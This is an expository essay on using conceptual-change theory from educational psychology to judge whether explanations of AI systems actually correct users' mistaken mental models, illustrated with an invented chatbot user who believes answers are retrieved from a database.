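# Conceptual-change theory as a test of whether explanations of AI systems improve users' understanding

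## What it means to judge an AI explanation by what the user learns

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users. It produces AI explanations, which are accounts of how a system works or why it gave a certain output. Researchers can judge an explanation by how closely it matches the system's computations, by how much users like it, or by what users learn from it. The last test covers what users believe about the system afterwards and what they can do with that belief. It is difficult to apply because people already have ideas about machines before they receive an explanation. Research on conceptual change, which developed largely in educational psychology, studies when people keep, adjust or replace such ideas.

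Many people believe that chatbots look up their answers in a database. In an August 2025 survey analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), 45% of 2,301 US adults picked that description, as did 44% of regular users. Suppose a user who believes this switches off web search and asks which Australian prime minister disappeared while swimming. The chatbot correctly names Harold Holt, and beneath the answer the interface shades each word of the question by how much it contributed. "Australian", "prime minister" and "swimming" are darkest, so the user concludes that these were the search terms.

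The shading accurately showed how strongly the answer depended on each word, and the user correctly read it as a ranking of words. But the chatbot had generated the name from patterns it learned in training, and the user still believed, probably a little more firmly than before, that it had looked the name up. If the user later asks about a prime minister who never existed, they will expect a database to return nothing, so any biography the chatbot gives will look like a stored fact, even though the chatbot may have made it up.

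The case is invented, but real users do something similar. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants mostly read correctly what an explanation showed. When asked about something it did not show, they often answered by making assumptions about how the explanation worked. For example, they looked at a curve of how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varied, and took properties of the curve as evidence of that feature's importance. These errors were about the explanation and what it could support, whereas the chatbot user already misunderstood the system itself before seeing any explanation.

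### Kinds of AI explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the refusal of one loan, while a global explanation accounts for the system's general behaviour. People often mix the two when they explain things to each other. In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) collected 73 cases of explaining and drew up separate models of local and global explaining. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023) observe that the global explanations in these cases often contained particular instances, and the local ones often contained a generalisation.

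The shaded question is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A system can also give its own reason in ordinary prose, which is probably the kind of explanation chatbot users see most often. Its fluency makes it appealing but also hard to check. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) describes a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which people playing the video game Frogger voiced reasons for their moves, and other participants rated how human and how understandable such reasons seemed. Neither rating would show whether a machine's stated reason matched the computation behind its move.

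### From a good explanation to a good mental model

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) diagrams a chain of effects that much explainable-AI research assumes. Instruction in how to use the system gives the user a first mental model. Explanations that are good and that satisfy the user then help refine it, and the better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance.

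A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which they can run in their head to predict what the system will do. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) defines it in nearly the same way, and relays a suggestion that the field study users' mental models instead of only building new explanation methods. To judge whether a mental model is good, a researcher has to compare it with a target model, the account of the system that the explanation is meant to leave the user with. The target model can be simple. For the chatbot, it might be just that the system builds an answer piece by piece from learned patterns, and that nothing in this process guarantees the answer is true.

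Hoffman and colleagues attach a measure to each part of the chain. Independent researchers check the explanation against a list of virtues such as clarity, and users rate how satisfied they are with it. Users then take tests of their mental model, in which they might predict the system's next output, draw a diagram of how it works or find the mistakes in a faulty description. The final measures are of trust and performance. The shaded question could pass the checklist. Its reader would probably also agree with the first item on the 2023 satisfaction scale, "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Only the tests of the mental model have much chance of revealing the error, and only if they include a question on which a database and a text generator would behave differently.

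Judging an AI explanation by what the user learns means examining whether it changes the user's mental model. If it doesn't, even a clear and well-liked explanation leaves the user with the old model, and any trust that follows is based on that model.

The chain's designers never treated it as settled. The 2018 version introduces it with the words "by hypothesis", and the 2023 journal version calls it "deficient" as a psychological model. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues more bluntly describe a "spoon feeding" paradigm, in which the system delivers an explanation and the user accepts it. They propose instead that users actively explain the system to themselves, with the system's help. They recommend letting users see failures, especially errors no human would make, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle, because a failure can be a sign that the user's mental model of the system does not fit.

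*Metrics for Explainable AI* warns that explanations can reinforce flawed mental models through too much detail, no chance to ask questions, users' embarrassment at their own ignorance, or too many loose ends. None of these affected the chatbot user. The explanation was short and easy to follow, and it went wrong because it fit a false belief so well. The paper also borrows the idea of "knowledge shields" from research on learning. These are arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding from correction. This idea comes closer to the chatbot user's case, but the user didn't need an argument because nothing on the screen seemed to challenge the false belief.

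### Adding knowledge and replacing it

The chain lacks a distinction that educational psychologists draw between states of prior knowledge. Michelene Chi's *Three Types of Conceptual Change* starts with learners who know nothing about a topic, or whose knowledge is correct but incomplete. In both cases, learning is enrichment, which adds missing knowledge without displacing any. *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (Chi, 2013) describes a different case, in which the learner holds naive ideas "in conflict with" the material to be learned. A prior idea that conflicts with the target model is a misconception, and conceptual change is the learning that replaces or reorganises it.

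A user who has never wondered where a chatbot's answers come from has a gap in knowledge, while one who believes they come from a database has a misconception. Learners often fit new information into an existing idea without changing the idea, which is called assimilation, and the user with the misconception may do this with the shaded words.

Assimilation comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who paired it with accommodation, in which an existing idea must change to fit a new experience. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes scientists as working for long periods within a shared framework, then abandoning it for another when its problems accumulate. Around 1980, researchers in science education combined Piaget's and Kuhn's ideas. They had noticed that students arrived in class with their own workable ideas about force and energy, absorbed the lesson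 into those ideas, and ended up with something the teacher had never taught. This raised the question of whether students, like Kuhn's scientists, would need grounds for giving up a framework.

Explainable AI research has borrowed little of this theory. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues say that self-explanation changes preconceptions through both assimilation and accommodation, but they do not specify when each occurs. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* says that an explanation's success depends on its quality, completeness and fit to the user's mental model, and calls for explanations that "match or manage to calibrate" that model. An explanation may well do both for a user whose model has a gap, but the shading corrected nothing for the user who believed in the database, because it matched that user's model.

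The distinction also bears on whether offering more explanations can correct a misreading. After their interviewees had misread one explanation, Xuan and colleagues gave them others, first on a dashboard and then through a chatbot that picked a suitable explanation for each question. Neither reliably corrected the misreading. A redesigned chatbot, which pointed out what the first explanation could not support before offering another, did help people recognise unsupported inferences in an online study with 316 participants. The negative result rests on only nine interviews, and the misreadings were minutes old, so they are weak evidence about beliefs that users have held for years. But the pattern is what one would expect if giving people information and correcting a mistaken idea are separate tasks.

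### Knowing that and being able to do

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. Each ranges from shallow to deep. One of the paper's examples is a short program that prints the song about 99 bottles on a wall. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song, while someone with deeper comprehension notices that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing the grammar requires deep enabledness.

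A person can have enabledness without much comprehension, or the reverse. Native speakers of English use the present progressive correctly but often cannot explain why, and students can know a great deal about learning strategies without recognising a situation that calls for one. The paper treats extreme cases as rare, though, because practice tends to deepen comprehension, which in turn tends to improve practice.

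In its AI example, an automated system has refused a bank customer's loan application. The customer asks how the decision would change with a different income, amount or term, and discovers that small changes to several inputs can work better than one large change. Further experiments make the customer better at predicting the decision and at choosing a loan that the bank would grant. This is a plausible account of learning from counterfactual explanations, but the learning is enrichment, because the customer starts out knowing how to read the explanations and little about lending, and has no wrong theory to replace. Buschmeier and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can produce a false structure "at a very deep level", but their scheme grades understanding by depth and has no separate scale for whether the understanding is correct.

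That matters for testing because a false model can improve people's performance. Our chatbot user, convinced that the dark words were search terms, might start adding specific names and dates to questions, and might well get better answers. A test of prompt-writing would then show a gain in enabledness. Hoffman and colleagues cite a similar finding by Berry and Broadbent (1984) that people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Asking people to put their knowledge into words isn't a safe alternative, because felt understanding (how well users say they understand) can differ from tested understanding (how well they predict, explain or diagnose the system's behaviour). A better test would give the user a task on which the misconception and the target model lead to different answers, like the question about the nonexistent prime minister.

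### Proposals to judge explanations by learning

In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) treat users as learners, arguing that many, if not all, of explainable AI's design goals are learning goals. They take three practices from the learning sciences. In backward design, designers first decide what learners should be able to do, then how to test it, and only then what to teach. In participatory design, users help to set those goals and tests. "Closing the loop" means revising the material using data on how people learn from it.

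Their case is a risk-scoring tool that has helped staff on a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, prioritise calls since 2016. In earlier fieldwork, members of the team had found that workers got little or no opportunity to learn about the tool. One learning objective is for workers to be able to identify cases where the model may be more or less reliable. The team made early sketches of two exercises with immediate feedback. In one, workers make practice decisions on historical cases, and in the other, they play a game of guessing the model's score. The paper reports no learning results.

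The paper also doesn't use conceptual-change theory, although the theory suits the case. Workers were concerned with short-term danger to a child, while the model predicted much longer-term outcomes as indirect proxies for risk. According to the paper, workers were unsure how to combine the two. Suppose instead that a worker firmly believed the score measured immediate danger. Since the same facts often raise both kinds of risk, that worker might become quite good at the guessing game while still holding that mistaken belief.

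Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) build on this proposal in a position paper, *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*. They want learning theory to guide how designers assess what users need, deliver explanations and evaluate them. They draw on eight families of theory: behavioural, cognitivist, constructivist, experiential, humanistic, reflective, social and motivational. The choice of theory affects what an explanation is meant to do. On a behavioural view, it can serve as feedback that reinforces or discourages an action, while on a reflective view it should provoke thought. They also accept that explaining the algorithm may sometimes be unnecessary, if users can learn enough by probing the system or hearing about its limits.

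The paper does not include conceptual change among the learning theories it lists. Some of those theories come close, especially constructivism, which holds that learners build knowledge from their own experience. But the paper describes reflective learning as integrating new knowledge into existing knowledge, which is what the chatbot user did. It also advises designers to tailor explanations to what the user already knows. This advice is sound when the user only lacks information, but risky when the user already believes something false.

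In the talk *Evaluatory psychological framework for XAI explanations*, the psychologist Matija Franklin describes a simple behavioural test of learning, which is to take the explanation tool away and see whether people's behaviour changes. Behaviour that persists suggests that users have learned something, which a satisfaction rating can't establish. But a misconception would persist just as well. Backward design could address this problem, since its list of goals could include beliefs that users should no longer hold, each with a question that someone who still held the belief would get wrong.

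## The conditions under which people replace an idea

The standard account of when learners give up a framework is *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), by Posner, Strike and colleagues, four education researchers at Cornell University. They proposed that a person is likely to replace a central idea only after becoming dissatisfied with it and finding a new one that is intelligible, plausible and fruitful. These four conditions come from the philosophy of science, chiefly from Kuhn and from Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists drop a research programme when it keeps producing problems it can't solve and a rival looks more promising. To show what each condition looks like in a real learner, the team interviewed physics students and instructors about special relativity. The interviews did not test whether meeting all four conditions makes people change their minds.

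Learners use the ideas they already have to judge a new one. Posner and colleagues call these existing ideas the learner's "conceptual ecology". They include remembered failures of the old idea, familiar analogies, standards for what counts as a good explanation, basic beliefs about the world, and knowledge from other fields. A chatbot user's ecology might include years of experience with search engines and a conviction that computers store facts exactly. An explanation that seems obvious to an engineer can therefore seem absurd to this user, even if neither is careless.

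### The four conditions applied to a chatbot

Take again the user who believes in the database, and the target model in which the chatbot builds its answers from learned patterns.

People rarely rebuild a central idea while a smaller repair seems to work, so the explanation has to make the user dissatisfied with the idea that a chatbot is a database. It must show them something a database would not do. For instance, the user could switch off web search, ask about a made-up Australian prime minister, receive a detailed biography, and then learn from an on-screen notice that the man never existed. An evaluator could then ask, "Have you seen this chatbot do anything that a database wouldn't do?" A user who can't think of anything has little reason to consider another account of how the chatbot works.

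An idea is intelligible to people when they can reason from it, not just when they know what the words mean. They don't have to believe it yet. In the relativity interviews, one student read an explanation of why two clocks disagree and repeated it without hesitation, but never compared it with her own earlier attempt at the problem. An instructor remembered the same passage less completely because he had been using it to sort out his own ideas. Fluent recall is therefore poor evidence that someone has grasped an idea. A conditional question tests whether chatbot users can reason from an explanation: "Suppose the chatbot did build its answers from learned patterns. What would it do if you asked about a person who never existed?"

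A user could answer that correctly and still think the account is false. One physics student read how relativity predicts that two clocks will differ but still insisted that time "only goes at one rate". To be plausible, a new idea has to fit the learner's other beliefs and seem able to solve the problems the old one left. It probably also has to account for the old idea's successes. The database idea easily explains why the chatbot was right about Harold Holt. An explanation that mentions only learned patterns makes that success look like luck, so it should add that many training texts link Holt's name with his disappearance. The evaluator could ask the user how a system without a list of prime ministers could name the right one, and whether they think this chatbot works that way.

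A fruitful idea helps with more than the puzzle that prompted it. A user who holds the target model can infer that questions about obscure topics are riskier than questions about famous ones, and that a chatbot asked for a source may invent one. To test for fruitfulness, the evaluator needs a situation the explanation never mentioned. The evaluator could show the user a legal argument from the chatbot that cites a court case, and ask what the user would check before relying on it.

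Posner and colleagues describe a gradual process with "much fumbling about, many false starts and mistakes", not a neat progression through these conditions. They also found that apparent change could be assimilation. A tutor on the physics course accepted that moving rods shorten, but attributed the shortening to distorted perception and still believed that the rods had a fixed length. Similarly, a chatbot user might learn to say that answers come "from patterns" while picturing the patterns as records in a database.

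### Why dissatisfaction is hard to produce

An anomaly is an observation that a person expects to fit their existing ideas but can't make fit. Posner and colleagues argue that an anomaly produces dissatisfaction only if the person understands why it is anomalous, believes they need to reconcile it with their ideas, cares about consistency, and sees that attempts to absorb it have failed. They thought these four conditions were unlikely to occur together. Their students had watched videotapes of two experiments in the course, but in interviews they showed little sign of noticing any anomaly.

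A chatbot makes even the first step difficult, because an invented biography can look exactly like a true one. Unless users check the biography or something on the screen shows that it is false, they will think the chatbot has successfully looked up another answer. Most of the chatbot's correct answers will also seem to confirm the idea that it retrieves them from a database.

Suppose the user does learn that the biography is false. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) draws on the history of science and on classroom studies to identify seven ways people respond to data that contradict their theory, only one of which is to change the theory. The responses differ in whether the person accepts the data, can explain them, and alters the theory.

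| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | What the database believer might do or think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore | No | No | No | Gives the notice no thought and asks another question |
| Reject | No | Explains them away | No | "The notice is wrong. He was probably a caretaker for a few days." |
| Exclude | Need not decide | No | No | "That was a trick question. I'm talking about normal ones." |
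| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | "Strange. There must be some reason it found that record." |
| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | "Somebody put a false entry in the database." |
| Make a peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Only at the edges | "It looks things up, and invents something if it finds nothing." |
| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | "It produces all its answers the same way, and some are false." |

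The peripheral change is the most awkward for an evaluator. A user who has patched the database idea in this way will correctly predict that the chatbot may invent a biography for a nonexistent prime minister, so the question that exposed the original misconception no longer does. A better question would be whether the chatbot could get a date wrong for a real, famous prime minister. A user with the patched idea would probably say no, because the database would hold the date, but under the target model the error is possible.

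Students in the classroom studies defended their theories against contradictory evidence. In one study that Chinn and Brewer describe, students believed that a light bulb uses up electric current. Their teacher put a meter on each side of the bulb, and the two readings were the same. Some students concluded that "the apparatus is bust". In another study, undergraduates obtained correct laboratory results that contradicted their beliefs, and 45% of them said the results were wrong. One student read evidence designed to contradict the theory that a meteor impact caused mass extinctions, said that it "further proves" the theory, and then gave a higher rating of their belief in the theory.

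But anomalies do sometimes lead people to replace an idea. Two of the studies concerned the belief that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces. In one, 3 of 12 participants switched to the correct theory, that volume determines it. In the other, more than 70% of adolescents switched within a single session. The studies also differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that how a teacher presents the anomaly matters a lot.

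Several of the thoughts in the table would serve as what Paul Feltovich and his colleagues call knowledge shields. The physics student who believed in absolute time had one too. She compared the clock readings to potential energy, whose value depends on where one sets zero, and so decided that the strange results didn't "mean all that much".

The oversimplifications behind such shields can survive years of education. In *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991) found a general tendency among medical students to simplify complex material and named it the "reductive bias". Students often treated cardiac output, which is a rate of flow, as an amount of blood. They then expected higher output to raise the pressure in the veins, when it lowers it. Such errors often persisted after students had encountered the correct information.

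Hoffman and colleagues suggest that insight can consist of noticing one's own knowledge shield. They also recommend that researchers who ask users to predict an AI system's output collect a confidence rating and a justification with each prediction. For a user who believes the system looks up answers in a database, the justification is probably the most useful part, because someone who says "it will find nothing and make something up" has revealed what they added to their theory to keep it.

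### How a user might notice a conflict

A person may also fail to notice that anything contradicts their theory. According to Research Outreach, this is one of 11 types of response to anomalous data listed in a synthesis by Potvin. For AI explanations, this raises the question of what makes an explanation surprising to its reader.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people initially expect an AI system to decide as they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible decision, and shift their expectation towards the decision whose explanation is the closest match. The theory covers saliency maps, a type of feature attribution that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced its classification.

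The formal model is an application of Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the image, $e$ the saliency map and $c$ a label that the AI might have chosen. The user's belief after seeing the map is

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is what the user expected before seeing the map. The term $p(e \mid c, x)$ represents how likely the user would be to offer that map as a reason for label $c$, and it depends on similarity:

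$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim})\right]$$

The similarity, $\mathrm{sim}$, is 1 when the map on the screen has the same pattern as the map the user would have drawn for that label, and 0 when the two don't overlap. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how quickly the map's support for a label falls as the two maps diverge, and is the only number the researchers fitted to the data.

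Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI labelled a picture "toaster" and a 20% chance that it chose "quill". The saliency map has a similarity of 0.3 to the user's toaster map and 0.8 to their quill map, and $\lambda$ is 5. Seeing the map then multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by $e^{5 \times 0.5}$, or about 12, and the user's belief in "quill" rises from 20% to about 75%.

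To test the model, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 pictures and asked which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. The classifier had mislabelled 59 of them. One group of 41 people saw only the pictures, and their answers supplied the prior beliefs for the model. Another 46 also saw saliency maps. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions they thought mattered for the true label or for the alternative. These markings served as the maps that users would have drawn themselves.

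Without saliency maps, people expected the classifier to choose the true label 73% of the time, but it had done so for only about a third of the pictures. With the maps, their predictions were about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. Across the pictures, the accuracy that the model predicted for people who saw the maps had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their actual accuracy.

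That correlation is impressive, but the researchers had not planned the analysis, and some of the agreement must come from the prior beliefs, which they had measured directly. A planned comparison gives better evidence about the explanations themselves, because it showed that the full model predicted people's answers more accurately than the prior beliefs alone did. Comparing the maps therefore seems to capture something about how people read them.

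The theory also suggests why the shaded question in the chatbot example caused no conflict. A user who imagined a database search would have picked out the same words that the interface shaded darkest. Yang and colleagues tested beliefs about a classifier's decisions rather than about how it works, so this extends their theory beyond their evidence, but Bayes' rule applies to both kinds of belief. If a user thinks a text generator and a database are equally likely to produce the shading, it gives them no reason to change their idea, and if they think a database is more likely to produce it, the shading strengthens the misconception. Designers could easily check for this by asking users to mark the words they expect to matter before showing them the shading. If the two match, the shading is unlikely to make users dissatisfied with their current idea.

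The Bayesian model does not allow for people ignoring or rejecting an explanation, and people may be less even-handed than it assumes. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found in experiments that users adjusted their beliefs more readily when an explanation agreed with what they already thought. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that first impressions of an explainable system affected both the mental models people formed and how much they relied on it. Neither study involved chatbots. If the same tendencies apply there, a user who gets weeks of correct answers before an invented one will be harder to persuade than a user who gets an invented one on the first day.

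### Users with no reason to care

Posner and colleagues' central commitment is that "learning is a rational activity". They accepted that motivation affects whether people learn, but left it out of their account of what learning is. Pintrich, Marx and Boyle (1993), in *Beyond Cold Conceptual Change*, objected that such a model is "cold, or overly rational" and can't explain why students who have the knowledge they need for a task often fail to use it. They proposed that conceptual change also depends on learners' goals, how much they value the subject, their confidence in their ability, and whether they believe they control how well they learn.

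The database idea works well enough for a chatbot user who needs an email drafted in five minutes. Another user might notice that the invented biography makes no sense but assume that only an engineer could understand why. Either might keep the database idea even after reading an excellent explanation. Pintrich and colleagues' argument was theoretical, and they acknowledged that there was then virtually no research on motivation and conceptual change.

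By then, Strike and Posner had already revised the theory themselves in *A Revisionist Theory of Conceptual Change* (1992). They added motives and goals to the conceptual ecology, and allowed that a misconception may not exist as a definite belief until a teacher or researcher asks about it. A pre-test question such as "Where does the chatbot look up its answers?" could therefore plant the idea it is meant to detect.

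Janice Dole and Gale Sinatra went further in 1998 with a model in which the message and the learner's characteristics, including motivation, together determine how deeply the learner engages, and engagement leads to change. In *Conceptual Change in Science Teaching and Learning* (2018), Nadelson, Heddy and colleagues proposed a model in which a learner can drop out at several stages or return to an earlier one. In such models, a user who doesn't care how the chatbot works may never process the explanation enough to judge whether it is plausible.

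Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, apply a similar idea to AI explanations. They draw on Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's proposal that people seek information when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. People often misjudge these benefits. Someone who trusts a system may see no practical value in knowing how it works, and someone planning their finances may skip a section on the system's limitations because it would make them anxious. The position paper reports no new data, but it identifies a problem that is especially serious for conceptual change. Users with a misconception often believe that they already understand the system and see an explanation as redundant, so those who most need one may be the least likely to open it.

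This makes timing important. A user who has just discovered that an AI system invented a biography is puzzled and has a practical reason to want an explanation. On a welcome screen, the same explanation comes before the user has wondered about the problem. Beretta and Rinzivillo treat the best moment for an explanation as an open question, at least for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

Motivation also affects what an experiment can establish. Pintrich and colleagues observed that purely cognitive models suit "compliant subjects in an experimental setting" better than students in a classroom. Yang and colleagues excluded 13 of the 59 people who had seen saliency maps because they finished in under five minutes. That was reasonable for studying how people interpret an explanation when they pay attention to it. But some people also click through that quickly in ordinary use, and an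 evaluation should count how many do.

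## Four kinds of error and the explanation each one needs

Some misconceptions disappear after one sentence of correction, while others persist through years of physics lessons, even though the four conditions for replacing an idea are the same for all of them. Chi argued in 2013 that how easily a misconception is corrected depends on what is wrong with the idea. She sorted misconceptions into four kinds and matched each with its own way of teaching.

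Chi's scheme depends on the difference between a dimension and a value. A dimension is a property that things of a certain kind can have, and a value is what a particular thing has on that dimension. Reproduction, for example, is a dimension of animals, and its value is laying eggs for a salmon and giving birth to live young for a dog. Someone who thinks a whale is the same size as a salmon has the right dimension but the wrong value, and Chi calls this idea inaccurate. Someone who thinks a whale is a fish has put it in the wrong category, and may then wonder about things a whale doesn't have, such as gills. Chi calls this idea incommensurate with the correct one, because changing a value won't help when the dimension itself is wrong.

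An inaccurate idea can be a false belief, which is a single statement, or a flawed mental model, which is a connected set of statements. An incommensurate idea is a category mistake if the learner already knows the category the thing belongs to, and what Chi calls a missing schema if the learner doesn't. A schema is organised knowledge about a kind of thing, including how to explain what it does.

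### False beliefs

Many students believe that the heart puts oxygen into the blood. They are right that an organ does this but wrong about which one, so a teacher can correct them by telling them that it is the lungs. The teacher can refute the belief explicitly ("the heart does not oxygenate blood") or implicitly, by describing what the lungs do without giving the heart that role. Chi reports that both approaches worked in a study by de Leeuw. Hendrick, in *Well-Organised Misunderstanding*, quotes a figure from Chi's work: students revised 71% of 31 false beliefs after reading sentences that directly refuted them.

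Similarly, a loan applicant might believe that the bank's model uses her postcode when it doesn't. She knows that the model works from a list of inputs but is wrong about one item on the list. The bank could tell her that the model ignores postcodes, or show her the complete list and let her notice that postcode is missing. A counterfactual explanation would not correct her. If she learns that the bank would have approved the loan had she earned $5,000 more, she can still believe that her postcode counted against her. A feature attribution that shows only the three largest contributions would fail too, because she could assume that postcode came fourth.

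A misconception that fits into one sentence isn't always a false belief in Chi's sense. Many students think a thrown ball contains a force that keeps it moving. If a teacher replies that the ball contains no such force, or that it contains a different one, the students can still think of force as something a ball might contain. The evaluator therefore has to ask what the user assumes in stating the belief, as well as whether the statement is false.

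### Flawed mental models

A flawed mental model is a set of beliefs that fit together and lead to consistent but wrong predictions. About half the students in Chi's studies of the circulatory system had what she calls a single-loop model. They thought blood goes to the heart, picks up oxygen there, travels around the body and returns to the heart. In the correct double-loop model, the heart pumps blood to the lungs, where it picks up oxygen, and the blood then returns to the heart to be pumped to the rest of the body. The researchers identified each student's model from the pattern of their answers. They could then check the diagnosis by predicting how that student would answer new questions.

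A student with the single-loop model can read an accurate text without noticing any conflict. In Chi's example, a sentence says that the right side of the heart sends blood to the lungs and the left side sends it to the rest of the body. The student thinks of the lungs as one more place that needs oxygen, and so reads the sentence as describing a delivery of oxygen. The sentence contradicts the student's model as a whole but none of their individual beliefs, and they assimilate it into the model.

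Even so, correcting a model piece by piece sometimes works. Chi and her colleagues had students explain a passage about circulation to themselves as they read it. Of the eight who started with the single-loop model, five (62.5%) finished with the correct one. With so few students, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Chi also cites a study by Vosniadou and Brewer in which 12 of 20 children had a correct model of a spherical earth by the fifth grade. The proportion is similar, but those children had years of school and everyday experience, so it provides little support for the figure from a single text.

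Gadgil (2009) argued in *Effectiveness of Holistic Mental Model Confrontation in Driving Conceptual Change* that contradicting individual statements is less effective at changing a whole system of ideas. In an experiment she published with Nokes-Malach and Chi, college students who held the single-loop model of circulation prepared to read a text on the topic in one of two ways. One group compared a diagram of the single-loop model, which they agreed was their own, with a diagram of the correct model. The other group saw only the correct diagram and explained it to themselves. The group that compared the diagrams learned more.

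This is good evidence for showing people their own model, because the control was self-explanation, which is already an effective way to learn. But the successful group both saw the wrong model and made a comparison, and either could have produced the benefit.

Chi's count of students' correct beliefs about circulation may be the most useful result for anyone testing AI explanations. Across several studies, she found 22 students who had the single-loop model before any teaching, and each held between five and 35 correct beliefs. Four held at least 25. A student could therefore learn dozens of correct facts and keep the same faulty model. Users who answer more factual questions correctly after an explanation have learned some facts, but their model may not have changed.

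The most important facts are those that contradict a core assumption. Young children who hear that the earth is round may picture it as a pancake, because nobody has challenged their assumption that it is flat. Chi suggests refuting such assumptions directly, but in 2013 she knew of no study that had tried it. People can also keep flawed models of things they need to understand for their work. *Conceptual change challenges in medicine during professional development*, by Södervik, Mikkilä-Erdmann and Chi, covers medical students' first three years. Students with misconceptions about the heart and circulation were more likely to give lower-level answers when they had to apply their knowledge clinically.

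Some chatbot users may have a single-loop model too. A user might think that a chatbot learns as it talks, so that each correction they type permanently changes the underlying AI model. For a chatbot with no memory feature, the target model has two separate processes. In training, developers adjust the AI model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. During a conversation the weights stay fixed, and the chatbot can use an earlier correction only because the software feeds the previous messages back in.

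This user could know that the chatbot learned from a vast amount of text, that it can refer to something they wrote ten minutes ago, and that newer versions perform better. All three facts are true and fit the single loop. Telling the user more about the size of the training data would just add a fourth. A feature attribution that highlighted the user's earlier correction would look to them like proof that the chatbot had learned it permanently.

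Based on Gadgil's experiment, an evaluator could show the user two diagrams, one with an arrow from the conversation directly back to the weights and one without, and ask which is closer to their own idea and how the two differ. If the company uses conversations to train later versions, the correct diagram needs a separate arrow for that. The evaluator could then ask, "You correct the chatbot's spelling of your name and open a new conversation. Will it spell your name correctly?"

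### Category mistakes

Chi argues that many stubborn misconceptions in physics come from confusing entities with processes. Entities are objects and substances, which can have a colour or a volume and can sit in a container. Processes, such as melting or a baseball game, take time and have none of these properties. Many students treat heat as an entity, and everyday phrases like "Close the door, you're letting all the heat out" encourage this. A student who thinks that ice cools water because coldness flows out of it is making the same mistake. If told that ice contains no cold substance, the student may ask what other substance it contains.

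Chi's remedy is to tell learners that they have put a concept in the wrong category and to name the right one. Changing category isn't hard in itself, since most children eventually accept that whales are mammals. But learners must realise that they need to change category, and they must already be familiar with the new one.

The first requirement is difficult because people rarely have to reclassify anything in everyday life. They also take the boundaries between categories seriously from an early age. In work by Frank Keil, five-year-olds accepted that suitable alterations could turn a skunk into a raccoon, but not that any alteration could turn a live dog into a toy one.

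The user who believes the chatbot's answers come from a database has probably made a category mistake. This user thinks of an answer as a stored item, but under the target model it is the product of a process. One way to check is to see which questions make sense. "When did somebody last update this record?" is a reasonable question about a database entry, but it has no proper answer if the chatbot composed the text a moment ago.

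If a notice states only that an invented biography is false, the user can blame a bad database entry. The user then corrects a value but still puts the biography in the category of stored text. A better notice would read: "There was no stored biography. The chatbot composed this one, as it composes all its answers." Most users are familiar with improvised speeches, so they already have a category for text made up on the spot. A direct statement might be enough for them, as it is for children learning about whales.

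This classification is not certain, though. Language models can reproduce some passages from their training data word for word, so it isn't nonsense to say that they store text. The database idea could also be a flawed mental model that has the right category but the wrong mechanism. Chi identifies category mistakes partly by how strongly they resist correction, so that resistance can't also be independent evidence that the category caused the problem. Her main other evidence is the language people use, such as "molecules of heat", and her critics later attacked this kind of evidence.

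### Missing schemas

A willing learner can revise an idea repeatedly without getting closer to the correct one. Law and Ogborn (1994), in *Students as Expert System Developers*, had students write their ideas about motion as rules in Prolog, a programming language built on logical statements. The students could then run the program to see what followed from their rules. As Chi retells the study, one student wrote that an object's motion has a cause if something supplies it with force, and that gravity causes the motion if no other external force is acting.

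The student tested her program on a falling apple and expected it to name gravity as the cause. It didn't, because she had listed weight among the external forces. She took it off the list, but the program still gave the wrong answer because the list also included air currents, which affect anything in the air. She then changed the rule so that gravity would cause motion whenever nothing else did, and ran into further problems.

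Through all these repairs she kept her core assumptions that every motion needs a cause and that force is something objects can possess, pass on and use up. Unlike the students who declared their laboratory results wrong, she accepted the evidence each time and changed her rules. She could learn from the feedback that a rule had failed, but not that she had misunderstood what kind of thing force is. This is one student, and Chi chose the case to illustrate her theory. It still shows why letting users experiment with an AI system may not be enough, since they can keep improving their predictions by adjusting a mistaken idea without replacing it.

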